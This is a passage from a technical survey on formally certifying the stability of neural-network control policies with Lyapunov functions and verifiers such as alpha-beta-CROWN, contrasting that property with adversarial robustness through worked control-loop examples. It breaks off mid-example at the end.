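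Certifying only the largest level set that fits in the box also leaves out much of the box. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a loop has two state variables and every step multiplies the state by 0.9. Let V be the squared distance from zero and let the box run from −1 to 1 in each direction. Every trajectory that starts in the box stays there and converges, but the largest level set that fits is the inscribed circle, which covers 79 per cent of the area. The inscribed ball fills only 8 per cent of the box in six dimensions and 1.6 per cent in eight.

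Yang and colleagues' condition avoids both problems. For every state x in the box B, it requires that

either V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A state with V(x) ≥ ρ satisfies the condition automatically, so V has to decrease only inside the level set. The certified region is the part of the level set inside the box B, and it may extend to the box's boundary. From any state in this region, the next state lies in B and has a lower V, so it is also in the region, and the same holds for every later step. If the condition did not require the next state g(x) to lie in B, a trajectory could leave the box in one step and reach a state that was not checked.

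On the one-number loop with B from −10 to 10 and κ = 0.1, the state 6 no longer makes verification fail, because its V of 36 exceeds ρ. A halving search finds the largest ρ that passes, with a full verification run for each value tried. The value 25 fails because V falls by only 4 per cent at the state 4.5. Then 12.5 passes, 18.75 fails and 15.625 passes, and the search converges on 15.8, the square of 3.98.

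Within a run, the verifier bounds the decrease of V and the difference V(x) − ρ over each piece of the box. If neither bound is enough to verify a piece, the verifier splits it. The pieces around the equilibrium are the hardest to verify because the decrease shrinks to zero there, so even slightly loose bounds fail. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium.

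The May 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues uses the same condition to verify discrete-time loops. An engineer chooses a box and a level set, then rewrites "inside the level set, V decreases" as the either-or statement above. The verifier then runs its usual sequence of attack, bounds and splitting. The tutorial also gives similar conditions for continuous time and for bounded disturbances.

### Attacks during training, a proof afterwards

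A policy and a V will almost certainly fail this condition unless they are trained to satisfy it. Yang and colleagues train both together, using counterexamples. PGD starts from random states in the box and moves them towards larger violations of the condition. The violating states go into a training set, gradient descent adjusts the policy and V to remove the violations, and the cycle repeats. The method resembles adversarial training of an image classifier, except that PGD searches for a state of the plant instead of an altered image.

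The training loss has two more terms. The first penalises high values of V at selected states that the region should cover, which makes the region grow. The second penalises large weights, which tends to lower the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes the later proof easier.

Earlier methods ran a complete solver in every round of training to find counterexamples. PGD finds them much faster, so Yang and colleagues run the verifier only after training. They still need it because PGD can miss violations of a Lyapunov condition, just as it can miss adversarial images.

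The region where V must decrease also affects whether training succeeds. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, PGD kept finding counterexamples when V had to decrease throughout the box. When V had to decrease only inside the level set, training produced a policy for which PGD found none.

The verifier may still fail to prove the condition for a network that satisfies it, because its bounds are too loose. The tutorial recommends certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. The training program divides the box into pieces, computes a guaranteed bound for each, and adjusts the weights to push the bounds past zero. For the planar quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth of the time to verify.

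### Verification times and the limit on dimension

Yang and colleagues verified stability for a pendulum in 33 seconds, a path-following vehicle in 39 seconds, and a hovering planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, in 1.1 hours. The networks are tiny compared with those used for image recognition. The quadrotor's policy, for example, has two hidden layers of eight units each.

Those policies receive the exact state. Verification takes longer when a policy receives only sensor readings, because another network, the observer, must estimate the state. The certificate has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose policy receives only the angle, and 8.9 hours for a planar quadrotor that holds its height using six lidar beams and has eight dimensions, including the estimation error.

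These were the first formal stability certificates for neural policies that work from sensor readings, but the lidar result covers a limited range of conditions. The certified region lies inside the box, which spans 10 centimetres above and below the target height and 36 degrees of tilt to either side. The proof also assumes that the lidar readings are exact and that only the starting state and the initial estimate are uncertain.

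The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. Cutting each side of a box into ten parts gives 100 pieces in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. The verifier cuts only where its bounds are too loose, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number of pieces still grows rapidly with dimension. Yang and colleagues describe the dimensions of their systems as moderate and leave policies that use camera images to future work. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, also name high-dimensional and partially observed systems as the main barrier to scaling.

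Other solvers can also prove Lyapunov conditions, but each restricts the problem. The sum-of-squares version of semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, needs polynomial equations. This excludes the lidar, because its readings cut off at five metres. A related method by He Yin, Peter Seiler and Murat Arcak bounds the network's activation functions between straight lines and certifies an ellipsoid of starting states. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* that this method scales poorly beyond about a thousand network parameters.

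Mixed-integer programming represents a ReLU network exactly, with a variable for each unit that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. But the plant's equations must be piecewise linear, and most plants' equations are not. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu et al., 2023) therefore encloses the equations between linear lower and upper bounds. If the solver returns a counterexample that does not hold for the true plant, the method divides the region further and tightens the bounds.

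Satisfiability solvers such as dReal search for a state that violates the condition, or prove that none exists. They accept general nonlinear equations but slow down badly when the formula contains neural networks. The table compares alpha-beta-CROWN with mixed-integer solvers, using results from Yang and colleagues, and with dReal, using results from the two-stage paper by Li and colleagues. A cart-pole is a cart that balances a pole, PVTOL is a simple model of a vertical take-off aircraft, and the Van der Pol oscillator is a standard test system with two state variables.

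| System | Other solver | Its time | Time for alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, discrete time | Mixed-integer | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path following, discrete time | Mixed-integer | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole, discrete time | Mixed-integer | 448 s | 129 s |
| PVTOL, discrete time | Mixed-integer | 1,935 s | 217 s |
| Path following, continuous time | dReal | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Pendulum, continuous time | dReal | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
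| Van der Pol, continuous time | dReal | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Cart-pole, continuous time | dReal | No answer | 76,443 s |

On the smallest problems, mixed-integer programming is competitive in speed with alpha-beta-CROWN, which spends most of its 11.3 seconds on the pendulum starting up. Mixed-integer programming becomes slower relative to alpha-beta-CROWN as the dimension increases.

The continuous-time cart-pole took 21 hours. In continuous time, V must have a negative rate of change, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the plant's velocity, so the verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities. Its straight-line bounds on products are loose. The region was also far larger than in the discrete-time test.

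### Larger regions from two-stage training

Training on counterexamples works best when the policy and V already nearly work, and the box limits how far the region can grow. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues addresses both limitations for continuous-time loops. It uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a function W that is zero at the equilibrium, stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its boundary. One way to construct W is to add up the distance from the equilibrium along the entire trajectory and map the total to the range from 0 to 1.

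The one-number loop shows why this works. The squares of the states along a trajectory add up to 1.04 from a start at 1, about 75 from a start at 4, and about 660 from a start at 4.99, where the state stays near 5 for many steps. From a start at 5 or above, the total is infinite. Multiplying these totals by 0.01 and applying the hyperbolic tangent gives 0.01, 0.64, just under 1, and exactly 1, respectively. A value of 1 therefore marks where the region ends, whereas no particular value of an ordinary Lyapunov function such as x² does so by construction.

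In the first stage, Li and colleagues train a policy together with a network that approximates W. Random states would be poor training data because the cart-pole's final region fills less than 1 per cent of its box. They instead use PGD to choose a balanced set of states, some inside the current estimate of the region and others where the network's value is close to 1. They also enlarge the box during training so that it contains every state on the converging trajectories. The second stage removes the remaining violations with PGD counterexamples.

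On the cart-pole, the first stage alone produced policies whose sampled trajectories all converged, but PGD found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every run. A loop may well be stable even when the proposed V cannot be used to prove it.

The paper reports regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods. These ratios make the gain look bigger than it is, because volume multiplies the gains in every dimension. For the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, a region with 150,000 times the volume is about seven times as wide in each direction.

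That largest figure also lacks a full proof. For the quadrotor's full region, the evidence is that PGD found no counterexample. The verifier proved only that trajectories cannot leave a smaller level set, which took 58 hours. The largest gain with a full proof is on the cart-pole, where the region has about 330 times the baseline's volume, or about four times its width in each direction. The baseline succeeded in only one of five training runs. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables, a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer PGD searches still found violations.

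### Estimating the region when the policy uses a camera

When a policy works from camera images, the plant's equations may be known, but there is usually no formula for the image that each state produces. A verifier then has nothing to bound. Havens and colleagues instead use PGD to estimate the region of attraction directly, without a Lyapunov function. They take a ball of starting states with radius r, simulate the loop for T steps, and look for the start that ends farthest from the equilibrium:

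maximise ‖x(T)‖² over all x(0) with ‖x(0)‖ ≤ r.

If the largest value found is below a small threshold δ, the ball passes. A halving search then finds the largest ball that passes.

PGD needs a gradient, which Havens and colleagues estimate by changing each state variable slightly and rerunning the simulation. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, so each gradient takes three simulations. The policy receives two colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 42,336 numbers, but the search changes only the pendulum's starting angle and speed. They point out that this method would not work for an attack on the images, because each of the 42,336 numbers would need its own simulation.

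The method works on systems far beyond what a verifier can handle. On a test system with 1,000 state variables and a known region of attraction, it ran in under four hours on a laptop, whereas sum-of-squares methods have difficulty above ten variables. But its estimates were slightly too large. For a cart-pole balanced from images, with T = 200, the method returned a ball of radius 0.283 that included some states from which the cart-pole does not recover.

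Part of the error comes from stopping after T steps. A trajectory may be near the equilibrium at step T and leave later, or it may still be far away and converge eventually. In the one-number loop, for example, a trajectory that starts at 4.99 converges but is still at 4.6 after 20 steps. A larger T reduces this error but shrinks the gradient. A trajectory that starts at 0.5 is so close to zero after 20 steps that the slope of the final squared distance is about 10⁻²⁸. Ordinary gradient steps would never move away from that starting point, even if the ball extended to 6. Havens and colleagues mostly use a different update, which keeps only the gradient's direction and jumps to the edge of the ball.

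More basically, the search can't prove that a ball is safe. A single starting state that fails to converge shows that a ball is too large, but proving safety requires the true maximum, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. PGD can therefore overestimate the safe region, whereas a semidefinite certificate can only underestimate it. In a pendulum test where the policy received the exact state, the PGD estimates contained the semidefinite ellipsoid and were several times larger. An engineer could use them to estimate how much the ellipsoid leaves out, but should rely on the ellipsoid for a safety claim.

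### Errors in the certificate itself

Wu and colleagues said theirs was the first automated method to produce a provably stable controller for the PVTOL aircraft. Their check was meant to cover every state whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was between 0.1 and 1, which leaves out only a small box around the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues found that the code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state in which any of the six coordinates was below 0.1 in absolute value, such as a steep tilt with no sideways drift.

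The gap was meant to be a millionth of the box but was actually about 47 per cent of it. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues found that the corrected version could no longer finish training on this aircraft. The solver may have worked perfectly throughout, since the mistake was in the region it received. Yang and colleagues could reproduce the published results with the faulty code, so catching this kind of error requires comparing the region in the code with the region in the claim, not just rerunning the experiment.

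Even the intended gap in the proof weakens its conclusion. Verifiers have trouble proving that the Lyapunov function strictly decreases at the equilibrium, so most methods either leave out a small neighbourhood around it or tolerate small violations. Wu and colleagues show that, with such a gap, trajectories still reach the neighbourhood in finite time and keep returning to it, and that they also stay close by if the neighbourhood is small enough. This does not establish convergence to the equilibrium. On the cart-pole, the neighbourhood was 0.01 per cent of the box by volume but a tenth of its width in every direction.

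The two-stage paper leaves out a small level set of V instead of a box. Trajectories that enter this set cannot leave it, so the guarantee still covers them there, but it does not prove that they converge to a point.

A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In one of the tutorial's code examples, the verifier accepts a violation of up to 10⁻⁶. Suppose the motor in the one-number loop does not respond to commands smaller than 0.0005. Within that distance of zero, the plant runs uncontrolled and the state grows by a fifth at each step, so the equilibrium is unstable. But V = x² rises by only about 10⁻⁷, so the loop still passes the check. With κ = 0.1, the check does prove that the state ends up within about 0.003 of zero, which is good enough for most purposes. An accurate report would state that distance instead of claiming asymptotic stability.

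Some published certificates are not checked over a region. Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, fits a Lyapunov function V to recorded trajectories of a robot, without a plant model. The training penalises increases of V along the recording but tolerates some violations because real data are noisy. If a recording of the one-number loop ran 4, 3.8, 3.56 and on towards zero, V = x² would decrease at every step, but the recording would not show that the loop diverges when it starts from 6. The stated condition also lets V rise at any rate up to a positive constant, so V could grow without limit over a long run. Such a fit can summarise the robot's recorded behaviour, but it does not establish a region of attraction.

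A related problem arises when a robot learns its policy by trial and error. According to Kushwaha and Biron, it is an open question whether a learned Lyapunov certificate remains valid when the network only approximates V or when operating conditions differ from those in training.

### One verifier, two properties

Alpha-beta-CROWN can certify both an image classifier and a quadrotor. For the classifier, it bounds how far the correct label's score exceeds the others over a box of altered images. For the quadrotor, it bounds the decrease of the Lyapunov function V, which depends on the plant's equations, over a box of physical states.

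The Lyapunov proof still holds at the next step because the next state is in the same certified region, whereas a classifier needs a new certificate for each image.

The Lyapunov proofs above, however, assume that the policy receives its true measurements. They do not bound how much its action would change if someone altered those measurements, as a robustness certificate does. Since the same verifier can produce both kinds of certificate, readers need to know the function and the box to tell which property a certificate establishes.

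## Does a robust network make a stable loop?

Robustness does not imply stability, so an engineer cannot certify a policy on its own and then trust it in a loop. The one-number plant, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), provides four counterexamples. They omit the motor limit, so the policies may use actions of any size.

### Policies that react too little

The policy u = 0 outputs zero for every measurement, so its certified radius is unlimited and its Lipschitz constant is 0. No policy can be more robust, but this one leaves the plant uncontrolled, and any deviation grows by 20 per cent a step.

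A policy that reacts only slightly also fails. Suppose u(0) = 0 and the policy has Lipschitz constant L. The action at state x is then at most L|x| in size, so

|x(t+1)| ≥ 1.2 |x(t)| − L |x(t)| = (1.2 − L) |x(t)|.

If L is below 0.2, every deviation grows, whatever actions the policy outputs. With L = 0.15, for example, a deviation grows by at least 5 per cent a step. Adding a constant offset to the policy doesn't help, because the same calculation shows that any two trajectories move apart.

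A tolerance on the output can rule out stability in the same way. Suppose an evaluator requires that a measurement error of up to 0.1 never change the action by more than 0.01. If u(0) = 0, a policy that meets this requirement can apply a force of at most 0.1|x| + 0.01. The plant's own growth is 0.2|x|, which is larger whenever |x| exceeds 0.1, so no policy that meets the requirement can bring the state back from beyond that distance.

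Training for robustness tends to make a policy respond less to changes in its input, which can leave the response too weak to keep the loop stable. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) trained policies to imitate an expert while capping each policy's Lipschitz constant. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to follow a path. The learned policy matched the expert exactly when the cap was 1, which was above the expert's own constant of 0.51. When the cap was 0.1, measurement errors hardly affected the vehicle, but it followed the path poorly even with perfect measurements.

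*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) expresses this trade-off by writing the worst-case loss of reward relative to the expert as the loss from imperfect imitation plus a robustness term, which a lower Lipschitz constant reduces. For u = 0 the robustness term is zero, so all of the loss comes from imperfect imitation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar conflict in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step to increase its reward.

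Adversarial training can also make the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that overly aggressive attacks can leave a policy with nothing useful to learn. On the one-number plant, an attacker who may shift each measurement by up to 1 can make every state between −1 and 1 look like zero, so no policy can determine which way to push.

### The same policy behind a delay

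Without a delay, the policy u = −1.2x cancels the plant's growth exactly, so any deviation disappears in one step. Its gain, k = 1.2, is halfway between 0.2 and 2.2, the limits of the stable range.

Now suppose the sensor delivers each measurement one step late. The policy still multiplies its input by −1.2, and its certificate still holds, because a measurement error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.12 as before. But the loop has become

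x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1).

If the state has been 1 for two steps, its next values are 0, −1.2, −1.44, −0.29, 1.38, 2.00, 0.75, −1.51, −2.71. The swings grow because the policy is correcting a deviation that the plant no longer has.

To find the gains that still work, substitute x(t) = z^t into the delayed loop with a general gain k. This gives

z² − 1.2 z + k = 0.

The two solutions, called characteristic roots, are the delayed loop's eigenvalues, so asymptotic stability again requires both to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. For k = 1.2 the roots are complex and have size √1.2, or about 1.095, so the swings grow by almost 10 per cent a step. The delayed loop is stable only for k between 0.2 and 1, which is less than half of the original range. This reduction cannot be detected from the policy's equations alone.

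In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested how delays and attacks affect policies trained to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. In normal conditions, an ordinary network and a network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 did about equally well, with rewards of −153 and −157. When the measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, only the bounded network could still hold the pendulum upright. An attack of size 0.11 on the measurements had a similar effect, and the bounded network showed only small oscillations.

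In this experiment, lower sensitivity helped the loop, just as reducing k from 1.2 to 0.9 restores stability in the delayed one-number loop. But lowering it too far, with a Lipschitz bound of 3, harmed the pendulum's control. Barbara and colleagues also trained policies to play the video game Pong. Two of their network designs have true Lipschitz constants well below the stated bound, and neither produced a winning policy when that bound was 20 or less. These are simulation results, so they show a trend but do not prove stability for any of the policies.

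Changing the plant model can also destabilise a loop, even if the controller stays the same. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) tests a published pendulum controller, a short formula, in several simulators that use the same physics but compute each time step differently. In the original simulator, all 100 sampled trajectories settled upright. In another, some trajectories circled forever, and the average return fell from −150 to −703, where 0 is the best possible. The paper also gives a computer-assisted proof that these endless orbits exist and are not caused by rounding errors.

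The formula's sensitivity to its input was the same in both simulators. A deep network trained on the same pendulum performed much better, with returns of −149 and −138. On a cart-pole, however, smaller time steps revealed runs in which the motion kept speeding up under a deep network's control.

### Small errors in a sequence of actions

Some robots plan several actions from one observation and carry them out without looking again. Suppose an attacker alters that observation, and a certificate proves that each planned action changes by at most 0.01. On the one-number plant, the gap d between the attacked and the original trajectory can then grow as

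d(t+1) = 1.2 d(t) + 0.01.

Starting from zero, the gap after 20 steps is 0.01 × (1.2²⁰ − 1) / 0.2, or about 1.87. If the robot instead measures the state at every step and corrects it with k = 1, action errors of 0.01 never produce a gap larger than 0.0125. The bound on the action error is the same in both cases, but after 20 steps the gap is about 150 times larger without correction.

Carrying out actions this way, called action chunking, is nevertheless common and often works well. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without the policy. The one-number plant doesn't meet this condition, but many robot arms do because a fast low-level controller already moves the arm to the position the policy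 outputs.

Imitation learning raises the same problem, because training usually compares the learner's actions with the expert's one at a time. Suppose the expert uses u = −x, the learner uses u = −0.1x, and the demonstrations stay within 0.01 of zero. Their actions then differ by at most 0.009. But the expert's loop removes 80 per cent of any deviation at each step, while the learner's increases it by 10 per cent.

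Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such failures can occur even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. For some tasks, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations makes larger errors in operation than in training, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own plant but not the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which plant the learner faces. A learner that imitates the expert closely therefore risks destabilising one of the plants.

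If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth in general. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Zhang and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee by adding noise to the expert's actions, so that the data include the expert's recoveries.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult but stable plant. The policy u = 0, which sends the plant no input, had larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy. This policy is equally robust on any plant, yet it fails on the one-number plant.

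### Certificates for actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, a method that protects such a policy against false measurements. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extended it. CARRL uses a trained network that estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of each available action. If each measurement may be wrong by up to ε, the true state lies in a box around the measured state. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the box, then picks the action with the highest bound.

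For example, suppose turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 at the measured state, but its Q-value could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9 within the box. Going straight has a Q-value between 0.5 and 0.6 within the box. An ordinary policy turns left, while CARRL goes straight. CARRL also certifies that going straight is at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 worse than the best action at the true state.

This certificate concerns the network's own estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct after training. The plant affects the certificate only through the learned Q-values, so if the network overestimates the value of going straight, the certificate contains the same error.

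CARRL did improve results in simulation. On a cart-pole, where the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, an attack of size 0.075 reduced an ordinary policy's average from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200, the maximum. The 2019 paper reports a smaller recovery under random noise, from 141 to 180. The calculation is also fast, at about 0.7 milliseconds per decision on the cart-pole.

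Too large an ε makes the policy overcautious. In a task where a robot had to pass a pedestrian, CARRL with ε = 2.0 chose the action with the best lower bound on its Q-value at every step, but the robot ran away and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the robot entering states unlike those in training, where the network's Q-values are unreliable.

Later methods certify the total reward of an episode instead of each action. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes policy smoothing, which applies randomized smoothing to complete trajectories. The evaluator samples many noisy runs and computes a lower bound on the expected reward under attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends such bounds to risk-averse objectives, which penalise variable rewards as well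 as low ones.

These certificates come closer to a guarantee about the loop, because the sampled trajectories include the plant's response. But they cover only a fixed number of steps, and Li, Panda and Xiang limit the attacker's total perturbation over the episode. If that limit is a Euclidean norm of 1 and the episode lasts 200 steps, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can change each measurement by only about 0.07.

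A policy can also earn full reward even if the loop is unstable. On the one-number plant, the policy u = −0.19x lets deviations grow by 1 per cent a step. A state that starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.007 after 200 steps, so the policy would earn full reward in a 200-step episode for staying between −1 and 1. The state leaves that range after about 700 steps.

A trained policy can also earn a high reward in a loop that is sensitive to small differences. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly two nearly identical simulations move apart under the same policy. They used the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small gap grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt), so nearby trajectories converge if λ is negative. One policy kept a simulated two-legged walker standing with an average reward of 973 out of 1,000, but its exponent was 0.169,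 so small gaps grew by about 18 per cent a step, almost as fast as on the uncontrolled one-number plant.

Without a policy, the exponent was zero in all the environments, so the trained policy had introduced the sensitivity. The walker's reward could still remain high because its trajectories stayed within a limited region. When Young and Pugeault penalised diverging predictions during training, the exponent for the standing walker fell to 0.065, but the exponent remained positive in six of the seven tasks. They did not certify how sensitive the policies were, so the experiment shows that a policy can earn high reward without making the loop stable, but it does not directly compare stability with certified robustness.

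### What the plant adds to the proof

A robust network does not guarantee a stable loop, because robustness is a property of a function and stability is a property of the whole loop. The policy u = −1.2x has the same robustness certificate with and without the delay, but only one of the two loops is stable. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) similarly distinguishes verifying a network in isolation from verifying it in a feedback loop. In a loop, each output can affect the next input, so any looseness in the bounds builds up over time.

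A Lipschitz bound does prove stability if the plant is already stable and the policy's gain is small enough, as the small-gain theorem implies. For example, if the one-number plant multiplied its state by 0.8 instead of 1.2, the closed loop would be asymptotically stable under every policy with u(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.2.

For other plants, a Lipschitz bound can still be part of a stability proof. Al Makdah and colleagues start from an expert policy that stabilises the plant, then treat the learned policy as the expert plus an error. That error is at most the learned policy's Lipschitz constant times the measurement error, plus the error from imperfect imitation. If this bound is small enough for the plant, the state stays within the region of interest and ends up near the equilibrium.

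A Lipschitz bound can also limit the effect of an inaccurate plant model. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that certifying stability over a region requires reliable knowledge of the plant's dynamics. Suppose the model's error is zero at the equilibrium and changes by at most 0.02 per unit of state and 0.05 per unit of action. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is 1, the error at state x is at most 0.07|x|. For the one-number plant with k = 1, the state then shrinks to at most 0.27 times its size at each step, so the loop is stable. This conclusion depends on the bound on the model error as well as the policy's Lipschitz constant.

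An engineer can also build the stability requirement into the policy. *React to Surprises* (2025) presents a family of neural policies that all keep the closed loop stable, whatever reward, data or training algorithm the engineer uses. Training within such a family can reduce a policy's sensitivity without making it too weak to stabilise the plant.

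## Does a stable loop withstand an adversary?

Stability does not imply robustness either. When an adversary alters every measurement or continually disturbs the plant, some stable loops hardly react, others amplify the attack many times over, and a few cannot tolerate any attack, however small.

### Three loops with the same Lyapunov function

Take the one-number plant, again without a motor limit, and let an attacker add an error n(t) of size at most e to each measurement. The policy now outputs −k(x + n), so the loop becomes

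x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t) − k n(t).

Every step multiplies the existing deviation by |1.2 − k| and adds at most k e. The contributions of past errors form a geometric series, so once the effect of the starting state has died out, the deviation is at most

k e / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

An attacker who picks the sign of each error can come arbitrarily close to this bound. Dividing the bound by e gives the disturbance gain, which is the worst-case ratio of the largest lasting deviation to the largest perturbation. This gain is 5 for k = 0.25, 1.2 for k = 1.2, and 43 for k = 2.15. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1, the attacker can keep the state about 0.5, 0.12 or 4.3 away from the equilibrium for these three values of k, respectively.

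The Lyapunov function V(x) = x² certifies all three loops. Each step multiplies V by (1.2 − k)², which is 0 for k = 1.2 and 0.9025 for both k = 0.25 and k = 2.15. The last two loops therefore converge at the same rate, yet an attacker can do almost nine times as much damage to one as to the other. An engineer cannot tell which loop is more vulnerable from the nominal certificate alone, because it is computed without any measurement error.

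The disturbance gain is the product of k and 1 / (1 − |1.2 − k|). The first factor, k, is the policy's Lipschitz constant, which a robustness certificate would bound. The second also depends on the plant and measures how much errors accumulate in the loop. It is 1 for k = 1.2 and 20 for the other two loops. The policy with k = 0.25 responds least to a false measurement, but its loop corrects deviations so slowly that the attack does about four times as much damage as with k = 1.2.

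The worst error pattern also differs between the loops. With k = 0.25, a constant error does the most damage. With k = 2.15, the state overshoots zero at each step, so the attacker has to flip the sign of the error every time to reinforce the swing. After 50 steps, the deviation is about 40e. A constant error shifts the same loop by only 1.1e, and random errors of +e or −e typically shift it by about 7e. Testing with a miscalibrated or noisy sensor would therefore make the loop look much safer than it is, just as testing with random noise does for an image classifier.

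### Escape from the region of attraction

A linear loop that is asymptotically stable has a finite disturbance gain, so a bounded attack cannot drive its state to infinity. This guarantee no longer holds when the motor's actions are limited. With k = 1.2 and actions limited to size 1, the loop without disturbances converges from every start between −5 and 5, as it did with k = 1.

Now suppose a steady wind adds 0.05 to the state at every step. At 4.9, the motor pushes back with its full force, and the state moves to 1.2 × 4.9 − 1 + 0.05 = 4.93. The next two states are about 4.97 and 5.01. From there the state grows without limit, even if the wind stops. Without the wind, the state would have moved from 4.9 to 4.88 and eventually to zero.

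A wind of strength d leaves only 1 − d of the motor's force to counter the plant's growth. The loop then recovers only from starts within 5(1 − d) of zero on the side the wind pushes towards. That distance is 4.75 for d = 0.05 and 2.5 for d = 0.5. The region of attraction is correct without wind, but a state near its edge has almost no protection against wind.

Attacking the sensor would be much harder at that point. The policy outputs −1, the motor's limit, for every reading above 0.83, so an attacker would have to lower a reading of 4.9 by more than 4 to change the action. This saturation makes the policy's certified radius grow towards the edge of the region, where the loop is least able to resist a push.

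### Driven to infinity by a fading disturbance

The wind never stops while the state is inside the region, and the region is limited. Teel and Hespanha (2004) showed in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity* that a loop can fail even when neither condition holds. Global exponential stability (GES) is a very strong form of nominal stability. From any starting point, the distance to the equilibrium is at most a constant times the starting distance, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with time.

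Their discrete-time example has two state variables, a and b, and a disturbance d:

a(t+1) = h(a(t) b(t)) a(t), b(t+1) = d(t).

The function h is continuous, never exceeds 2 in absolute value, and satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. One choice is h(s) = 2 min(|s|, 1). Without a disturbance, b is zero after one step. The product ab is then zero too, so a is zero after the second step. Every trajectory therefore reaches the equilibrium within two steps.

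Suppose the loop starts at a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, so that the product is 1 and a doubles. The disturbance then sets b to 0.0005, which keeps the product at 1, and a doubles again. With disturbances of 0.0005, 0.00025, 0.000125 and so on, a goes through 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 and keeps doubling forever. The disturbances add up to 0.001. If the loop starts at a = 1,000,000 instead, a total of 0.000001 is enough.

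The example works because h depends on a product. When a is large, a tiny change in b determines whether a doubles or vanishes. Teel and Hespanha point out that this cannot happen if the loop's equations are globally Lipschitz, meaning a single Lipschitz constant holds over the entire state space.

They also show that any valid Lyapunov function for this loop must become steeper and steeper far from the equilibrium, so that a small push there can undo an arbitrarily large decrease. Suppose a function V grows without limit in every direction, never increases along undisturbed trajectories, and has a slope of at most M everywhere. Disturbances that add up to 0.001 could then raise V by at most 0.001 M in total, and the state would stay bounded. Since the state does not stay bounded, no such V exists. The usual Lyapunov conditions require V to decrease but do not limit its slope.

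Fading disturbances arise in loops that use an observer to estimate the state, because a good observer's estimation error shrinks exponentially. Teel and Hespanha show that a policy and an observer can fail to stabilise a nonlinear plant together, even if the policy stabilises it when given the true state and the observer's error vanishes. Proving these two properties separately is therefore not enough. The certificates that Yang and colleagues computed for policies with observers avoid this problem because they cover the state and the estimation error jointly.

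### Predictive controllers with no tolerance at all

In the example above, small disturbances are dangerous only far from the equilibrium. Some controllers, however, fail under arbitrarily small disturbances even when the system starts at an ordinary point. The known examples come from model predictive control, a method common in the chemical industry. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to compare plans several actions long, chooses the one with the best predicted performance, applies only its first action, and then plans again from the next measurement. According to Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), most industrial versions ignore disturbances when planning.

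Andrew Teel devised an example that one can work out by hand. The state is again a pair (a, b), and r is its distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0). The action u lies between −1 and 1, and the plant moves to

(a(1 − u), r u).

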